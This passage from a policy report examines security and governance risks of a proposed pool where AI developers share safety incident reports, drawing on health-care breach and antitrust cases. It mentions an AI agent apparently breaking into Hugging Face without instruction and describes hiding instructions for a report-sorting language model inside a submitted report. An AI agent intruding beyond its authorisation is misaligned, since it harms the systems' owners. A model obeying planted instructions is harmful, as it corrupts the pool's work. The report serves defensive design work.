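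Health care has had several breaches through shared suppliers. AdventHealth's *Oracle Health Data Incident* describes an intruder who got into old servers at Oracle Health, a patient record software company, as early as January 2025. AdventHealth was one of many providers affected, even though it had already stopped using the company's software at the locations involved. TriZetto, which checks patients' insurance for many clinics, detected an intruder in October 2025 who had been viewing records since November 2024. Paubox's *More than 19M affected by healthcare data breaches in 2026 so far* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 3.4 million. The Dimock Center, a Boston health centre that uses TriZetto, stressed in its *Notice of TriZetto Provider Solutions (TPS) Security Breach* (2026) that its own systems weren't involved. Each supplier's customers could have been exposed together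 even if they had kept their records in entirely separate databases, though neither supplier is a regional exchange.

Balsari and colleagues' proposal has a version of this problem, since it relied on India's universal identity system to decide who could see which data. Running a federated network without a shared way of checking identity is much harder than running one without a central data store.

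The 2 percent is also a guess, and the risk may vary between organizations. A specialist operator may protect data better than a small start-up does, but a bigger collection may attract more skilled attackers. If the operator cut its risk to 0.5 percent, the central copy would add three stolen reports a year instead of 12.

### Why an AI pool would be a different target

An attack prompt loses most of its value once developers have fixed the flaw it exploits, whereas a stolen birth date stays useful to a thief for decades. Someone who stole the pooled data would therefore need to use the prompts quickly. Acting quickly has become easier. Gee describes a Russian ransomware group that uses AI to turn newly published software flaws into working attacks within 24 hours, which used to take weeks.

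So the number of unrepaired flaws in the pool matters more than its total size. If the six developers submit 600 reports a year and take an average of 30 days to fix each flaw, the pool contains about 600 × 30/365 = 49 unrepaired flaws at any time. If fixes take 90 days, it contains about 148. Repairing flaws three times as fast would reduce the damage from a theft as much as keeping two-thirds of the reports out of the pool.

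The likely intruders are different too. The criminals who attacked Change wanted money, and a victim at least learns from a ransom demand that something is wrong. A government that wanted to know which safeguards fail would keep quiet, as SingHealth's attacker did for ten months. It might be interested in only one developer, much as SingHealth's attacker was most interested in one patient.

A rival might want early results from an unreleased model. An established company would risk prosecution and embarrassment by breaking in, so an ambitious employee or a contractor seems more likely to try it. An AI agent could also break in without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

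### False reports

Altered records have caused less trouble in health care than stolen ones. In the SingHealth case, the authorities said nobody had changed any records, according to BTW Media. But a false report in an AI pool could lead all six developers to make the same mistake, whereas a false medical record mostly endangers one patient.

An attacker could report that a harmless style of question about viruses is a new way to extract weapons advice. Developers who blocked such questions would turn away real researchers. The attacker could also describe a genuine flaw and recommend a fix that opens another one. An attacker might not need access to the pool, because it could stage a convincing incident as an ordinary customer of D, and D would report it in good faith.

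Attackers can also exploit the way a pool processes its reports. If a language model sorts the reports, an attacker can hide instructions for the model in one of them. Staff can't simply reject reports that contain suspicious prompts, because collecting such prompts is one of the pool's purposes. False reports can defeat the rule that the pool announces a fault only after three developers have reported it. An intruder with two members' logins could report the same fault from both accounts. If the pool then announced the fault, the intruder would know that at least one other developer had seen it.

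If the pool waited for a second developer to reproduce each fault before telling everyone, it would delay many true warnings. Suppose six of the 600 reports are false, and another developer can reproduce 60 percent of genuine faults and 2 percent of false ones. Waiting would almost certainly stop at least five of the six false reports, but it would also hold back about 238 genuine ones. Some faults affect only one company's models, so a failure to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that somebody invented it.

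It would be better to send unconfirmed reports with a clear label and bar members from acting on them automatically. Engineers could then look for the fault in their own systems at once, but nobody would block a type of question or install a fix until someone had tested it. This would delay the response to an urgent warning by a few hours, which could matter during a live attack.

### Defences and what they cost

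The cheapest defences would have helped in the best-documented cases. Attackers could get into both Change and SingHealth without a second proof of identity. SingHealth's attacker also copied the records of nearly 190,000 patients a day on average, far more than any doctor could read. In the pool, a limit of ten full reports a day would force a thief with D's login to spend 50 days collecting the other developers' 500 reports. The limit would also delay an analyst with a good reason to read 200 reports in an afternoon, so the pool would need a way to grant exceptions.

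**Delayed or partial deposit.** Developer A could fix a flaw before reporting it, so that a stolen report couldn't be used against A's own model. But other developers with the same flaw would stay exposed for longer. If A needs 30 days to fix the flaw and B needs 20, B is safe on day 20 if A reports at once, but on day 50 if A waits. Or A could send a short description immediately and the working prompt later. B could then start looking for the flaw, but would have trouble checking its fix without the prompt.

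**Encryption with divided keys.** The pool could encrypt its most dangerous material and split the key among the developers, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the key is 7, for example, the operator draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 at each step. A gets the height after one step (10), B the height after two (13) and C the height after three (16). Any two of them can combine their points to redraw the line and find that it starts at 7. One alone can't, because a line through a single point could start at any height. With a suitable curve instead of a line, three parts are needed to recover the key. Real systems use enormous numbers and the same wrap-around arithmetic as the secure sum.

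If six developers each hold one part of the key and any three parts can recover it, a thief who has copied the encrypted store still needs three parts to read it. If each part has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least three are stolen in the same year is about one in 6,500, again assuming the thefts are independent.

But somebody has to unlock the data to search them, and an intruder already inside the system can read whatever is unlocked. The hospital association found that intruders had used stolen logins to read encrypted health data. Divided keys therefore suit rarely needed material, such as full logs and working prompts, while searchable summaries stay outside the divided-key scheme. Finding three key holders at night would also take time that a developer under attack may not have.

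**Short retention** limits how much a thief can steal. If 600 reports arrive each year and the pool keeps each for three months, it holds about 150 at a time. Without deletion, it would hold 1,800 after three years. But short retention also makes rare patterns harder to detect. If a fault appears at random six times a year on average, the chance of seeing at least three cases is 94 percent over a full year but only 19 percent over any given three months. The pool could delete the prompts and logs early but keep a one-line description of each fault for years. It would also have to delete its backups of the prompts and logs and check that its suppliers had done the same, or old copies could be exposed in a breach like Oracle Health's.

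**Tamper-evident logs.** Software can calculate a short fingerprint of any file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old report, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those of the entries that follow. The operator could recalculate them all to hide the change, so each developer should regularly save a copy of the latest fingerprint. Such a log is cheap to run, and if it stores only the fingerprints, the pool can delete reports after a short time without breaking the chain.

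The log would show if somebody changed a report after it arrived, but not if the report was false from the start. It can also record who opened each report, which helps only if someone reads the record and is willing to raise the alarm. At IHiS, staff noticed the attack, but managers didn't pass the warning on. The pool's rules could let any analyst cancel a suspicious login without asking a manager, even though some of those alarms will be false.

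**A way to work without the hub.** An outage at the pool would do much less harm than the one at Change Healthcare, because most searches for patterns can wait. Developers would still need to send urgent warnings, so each should keep an up-to-date list of the others' security contacts outside the system and practise using it. The list would cost almost nothing to keep, but an attacker could use it to impersonate one of those contacts, so members would have to agree on a way to verify callers.

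## When one party controls the hub

*Capture* happens when one member, supplier, funder or government gains control of a shared body and uses it to serve its own interests. Passwords and encryption do little against a party that is allowed to run the system. Capture can be legal, and the other members may take years to notice because the hub keeps working.

If developers A to F shared a hub, the options would depend on who controlled it:

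| Controlling party | Entry rules | Others' queries | Findings | New uses of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant member | Votes for conditions a small rival can't meet | Reads them through staff it lends to the hub | Delays a warning about its own product | Plans its products around rivals' weaknesses |
| Supplier of essential software | Decides which systems can connect | Reads the logs it maintains | Changes the search so that some reports rarely appear | Improves the products it sells |
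| Main funder | Pays only if certain companies stay out | Asks for usage figures as a condition of payment | Stops paying for an awkward study | Pushes the hub to sell access |
| Government | Requires a licence or security clearance | Demands the logs by law | Classifies them as secret | Uses safety reports for investigations or spying |

Burying a finding would probably be the easiest of these to hide. Suppose three members report a fault in a tool that A sells. If A controls the hub, it can delay the warning without deleting the reports by repeatedly asking the staff for one more check while customers go on using the tool. Each of the other members knows only about its own report, so none of them can tell that the warning was ready.

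The pool's staff may go easy on a major funder without being asked, because they can work out what losing it would do to the budget. If the pool costs $3 million a year and A pays $1.2 million of it, the other five pay $360,000 each. Without A, they would each have to pay $600,000 to keep the same budget.

### Surescripts

Surescripts carries electronic prescriptions from doctors' software to pharmacies. It formed in 2008, when a network owned by pharmacy associations merged with one owned by companies that manage drug insurance. Its owners were also its users, and they bargained against one another over drug prices, which might seem good protection against capture.

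In April 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Surescripts for illegally maintaining monopolies in routing (delivering prescriptions) and eligibility (telling doctors what a patient's insurance covers). The FTC put the company's share of each market at 95 percent or more. It alleged that Surescripts had locked in customers on both sides of the network with contracts that rewarded them for not using competitors, and had got a potential rival, RelayHealth, to agree not to compete.

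As a hypothetical example of such a contract, suppose a software company sends a million prescriptions a year, and the main network pays it 2 cents for each one, or $20,000 in total, but only if it uses no other network. A new network can carry only a tenth of the traffic because few pharmacies have joined it yet. To win that tenth, it would have to replace the whole $20,000, which comes to 20 cents per prescription. The software company can leave the main network at any time, but no newcomer can afford to pay enough to make up for the money it would lose.

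Surescripts denied breaking the law and defended the contracts as loyalty discounts. The judge refused to dismiss the case in 2020. In March 2023 he ruled that Surescripts had monopoly power in both markets, but he did not decide whether its contracts had unlawfully protected that power. The two sides settled in July 2023, before a trial on that question. The settlement barred Surescripts from the kind of exclusive dealing the FTC had complained about, and from enforcing non-compete agreements against its employees.

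A company can reach a 95 percent share partly by being early and useful, so the ruling on monopoly power doesn't prove the FTC's whole case. But mixed ownership evidently didn't prevent the contracts. Pharmacies and insurance managers could protect themselves from each other, but a would-be competitor wasn't represented. Owners can also sell their stakes, and in 2024 the private equity firm TPG bought a majority of Surescripts. An AI pool set up as a company could be sold in the same way unless its founding documents forbade it.

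### Particle Health and Epic

Someone still writes a federated network's rules, keeps its directory and supplies the software that answers queries, even though there is no central store to take over. In September 2024, Particle Health, a start-up that collects patient records through such networks, sued the record software company Epic over its role in supplying that software.

Epic and Particle both sell software that helps insurers obtain and use large numbers of medical records. Particle alleges that Epic used its power over hospitals' record systems to keep Particle out of this newer market. According to the complaint, Epic cut off some of Particle's customers from the records of hospitals that use Epic, made it harder for others to connect, and spread doubts about Particle's handling of privacy. Hospitals answer queries through Epic's software, so Epic could do this without holding the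 records itself.

Epic says it was protecting patients. It suspected that some of Particle's customers were claiming to treat patients when they wanted the records for something else. The suspicion had some basis, since Carequality later banned one of those customers, Integritort. But a company can have both a good privacy reason and a commercial reason for the same decision, and Integritort's conduct doesn't explain why Epic acted against other customers.

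In September 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed some of Particle's claims but let the main monopolisation claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Epic did what Particle alleges or whether it broke the law.

If D supplied the software that six AI developers used to answer one another's questions, it would have similar power. It couldn't necessarily read B's reports, but it could record who asked what. It could also release an update that delayed every answer to F by a week. F would see slow replies from five companies and might blame all of them. Whoever kept the directory could even remove F's entry. Every report would stay where it was, but the other developers' software would no longer send F any questions.

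### A government finds a new use for health data

NHS Digital held data centrally for England's health service, including the details patients gave when they registered with a doctor. The Home Office, which enforces immigration law, used these records to find people. In the first 11 months of 2016 it made 8,127 requests and traced 5,854 people through them. Under an agreement published in January 2017, NHS Digital could give the Home Office details such as a person's last known address, but not clinical records.

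The government argued that the information was administrative and that tracing immigration offenders served the public interest. Doctors' groups and charities objected that frightened migrants would avoid care, which could harm them and spread infections. Campaigners went to court, and Parliament's health committee called for the sharing to stop. In May 2018 the government limited the sharing to people facing deportation for serious crimes, and it later withdrew the agreement.

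Public pressure worked, but it took more than a year and depended on people knowing about the agreement. A government that took an AI pool's attack prompts for its own hacking operations would have strong reason to keep that secret.

The American government has already changed its approach to AI companies quickly. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how President Trump endorsed voluntary self-regulation and how, a few weeks later, his task force declared that reporting security incidents was "not optional". Developers who join a voluntary pool should probably assume that its purpose could change just as fast.

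Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that under the White House's plan, the Director of National Intelligence may permit industry leaders to create a self-regulatory body. An intelligence official's involvement could help protect secrets from foreign spies, but it could also make companies unsure who else would read their reports.

### Who runs the AI bodies

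The Frontier Model Forum, through which six large developers share information about flaws and threats, belongs to its members. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and their representatives make up its operating board. It falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, which may promote their members' common interests. It has a policy against lobbying.

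The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules favour established companies. *Membership* calls for proof that an applicant can build or deploy frontier models at scale, evidence of safety processes that could delay a release, and at least three years of financial support. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer that trails the leaders by 13 months could fail this test even if millions of people used its model.

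Applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to society. These conditions have a sensible purpose, since a pool of attack prompts shouldn't be open to everyone who asks. But they let existing members decide whether a competitor should learn about the attacks those members have seen.

#### SAFA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are still planning their standards body, SAFA. 李 reports that the working group has discussed possible leaders for SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the model testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's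 board.

The group hadn't approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration. People from both parties and from outside the companies could give SAFA some independence, but it's hard to tell from their names how much power they would have. An outside chair can't do much if the founding companies appoint the board and approve its budget.

SAFA would also write the tests that decide which models need assessment. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that this would create a barrier for competitors, especially developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. For example, a rule could require every developer to monitor its users, but developers of open models can't monitor people who run them on their own computers. The rule might still address a real danger, since those people can also remove the model's safeguards, so it would be hard to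 tell whether it was meant to improve safety or hinder competitors.

The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere has a stake in this because it competes with SAFA's founders, but the excluded companies are also the most likely to notice an unfair rule.

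#### SAFE

The draft for SAFE, the proposed incident exchange, addresses capture more directly. The Linux Foundation says no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and its processes should treat open and proprietary systems alike. People from across the AI field should govern the exchange, while governments could only observe.

Nvidia started the alliance behind SAFE. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) raises the concern that a single company had largely directed it. The alliance joined the Linux Foundation in September, a move the foundation presented as a step towards a shared, open set of defences (The Linux Foundation, 2026). A neutral host makes it harder for Nvidia to run the alliance alone. It does less to limit the influence Nvidia has from supplying much of the industry's hardware and lending engineers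 to write the drafts.

The risk for SAFE would be greatest when it gives advice. If a setup it recommended happened to work best with one member's software, that member would gain customers even if it never handled a report.

An observer without a vote can have influence too. A government agency, for example, may regulate the members, buy their products or open an investigation, and the members will keep this in mind when the agency asks a question.

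### Why developers want to run these bodies

Developers mainly argue that they have the people and the computers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal led to SAFA, wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money for such a body, because testing needs excellent engineers and a great deal of computing power. The government's testing centre has had trouble keeping its leadership. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation.

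Companies may also speak more freely among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on information sharing argues that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear exposure. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law let companies share. He promised not to advocate specific policies, but his advice against new institutions helps the Forum, which already runs a channel.

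Hospitals' distrust of the national safety database partly supports the argument about trust. But the same federal programme bars regulators from running a Patient Safety Organization, so government can set the rules for a reporting system and check how well it works without reading every report.

According to 李, the three companies originally planned for federal involvement, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first. So it's also unfair to say that they simply chose to avoid oversight.

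### The case for a public body

Critics of industry control often point to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, so an agency had a reason to keep its customers happy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this the closest parallel to AI developers paying for their own evaluations.

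FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that is the model for SAFA, also takes industry money. But its public board members must outnumber those from the industry, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The Information described SAFA as having no government oversight, so it would adopt FINRA's funding arrangement without one of FINRA's main checks.

Austin (2026) adds a democratic argument in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objecting that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions that affect everyone. He wants any new structure to be representative, transparent and accountable. The article cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, but this doesn't show whether they would want an agency to hold companies' near-miss reports. Few of them have probably considered that question.

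The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a public body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It could also become an unofficial branch of the intelligence services. The article instead proposes dividing the work, with neutral funding for writing the standards and company funding for shared testing tools.

The six developers could adapt that division. Outside funders would pay for the people who define a near miss and decide when to issue a warning, and members would pay for the database. If A then threatened to stop paying for storage, it would gain little influence over what the pool published. But outside funders can lose interest or have their own agendas, so the members would need a reserve large enough to cover a year or two.

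### How safeguards have worked in health care

One obvious safeguard is to limit each member's votes. Suppose the pool needs more than half of all votes to pass a decision. The other five members can vote yes or no in 32 combinations, and A has real power in those where its own vote changes the result:

| Voting rule | Combinations in which A decides | Combinations in which B decides |
|---|---|---|
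| By fees: A has 40%, the others 12% each | 30 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| By fees, capped: A has 20%, the others 16% each | 20 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| One vote each | 10 of 32 | 10 of 32 |

Under the first rule, A needs only one ally to win a vote, and the other five members can outvote it only if they all agree. The 20 percent cap helps, but A still has more than twice B's power.

Even when members have equal votes, they may not vote independently. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All five companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. An investor doesn't necessarily control how a company votes, but a pool should at least require members to disclose such ties.

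The Santa Barbara exchange gave every organisation on its council one vote. No member seems to have taken control of it, but equal votes gave nobody a reason to pay for it. A large AI developer might reasonably refuse to provide 40 percent of a shared hub's funding for a sixth of the votes.

**Mixed boards** have an uneven record for a similar reason. They protect the groups that hold seats. Surescripts' owners came from two sides of the market, and the FTC still accused it of shutting out rivals. FINRA's public majority is a stronger safeguard, but the Council on Foreign Relations article describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' own interests gradually pull the board away from the public interest. Under a loose definition, a former executive with shares in a member company could count as a public member. An AI pool could fill its public seats with independent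 evaluators, business customers and people who represent those harmed, and bar them from working for a member for some years afterwards.

**Published rules** let outsiders see when somebody breaks them. TEFCA's coordinating body, for example, published its drafts on vetting. But a software supplier can cut off access faster than a dispute can be settled. Epic stopped answering requests from some of Particle's customers before Carequality's dispute process had reached a decision. A pool could require its software supplier to get an independent reviewer's approval before cutting anyone off, with an exception of perhaps 48 hours for emergencies.

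**Outside audits** have found problems but done little to get them fixed. Contributions to the national safety database stayed low after the inspector general's first report, and the weaknesses found in SingHealth's security test weren't properly repaired before the theft. An auditor of an AI pool should be able to publish its findings without the board's approval. It should also look for warnings that staff prepared but never sent, because members can't see those.

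**Data that can be moved** give members a way out if the other safeguards fail. Iowa's change of operator shows that this can work, though not always smoothly. A right to leave is more useful if members hold it as a group. A developer that leaves alone takes only its own reports, but four that leave together could take most of the pool and start again. Their contract would have to let a majority move the whole system, including the links between reports, without the operator's consent.

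**Having more than one hub** is the most direct protection against dependence, but rivals need a realistic chance to win customers, as Surescripts shows. A pool's contract should never reward members for staying out of other pools. TEFCA has several approved networks, so a hospital can switch between them, but all of them depend on one coordinating body.

Splitting AI incident reports between hubs also has a serious drawback. Suppose A, B and C use one hub while D, E and F use another, and each hub announces a fault once three developers have reported it. If exactly three of the six have seen a fault, there are 20 possible groups of three, and only two share a hub. If every group is equally likely, there is a 90 percent chance that neither hub announces the fault.

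Each developer could send every report to both hubs, but that would create another complete copy that could be stolen. The hubs could instead exchange short descriptions of the faults, without names, prompts or logs, and count the reports together. They would have to agree on the labels and on who keeps the combined count, and whoever keeps it would need many of the same safeguards.
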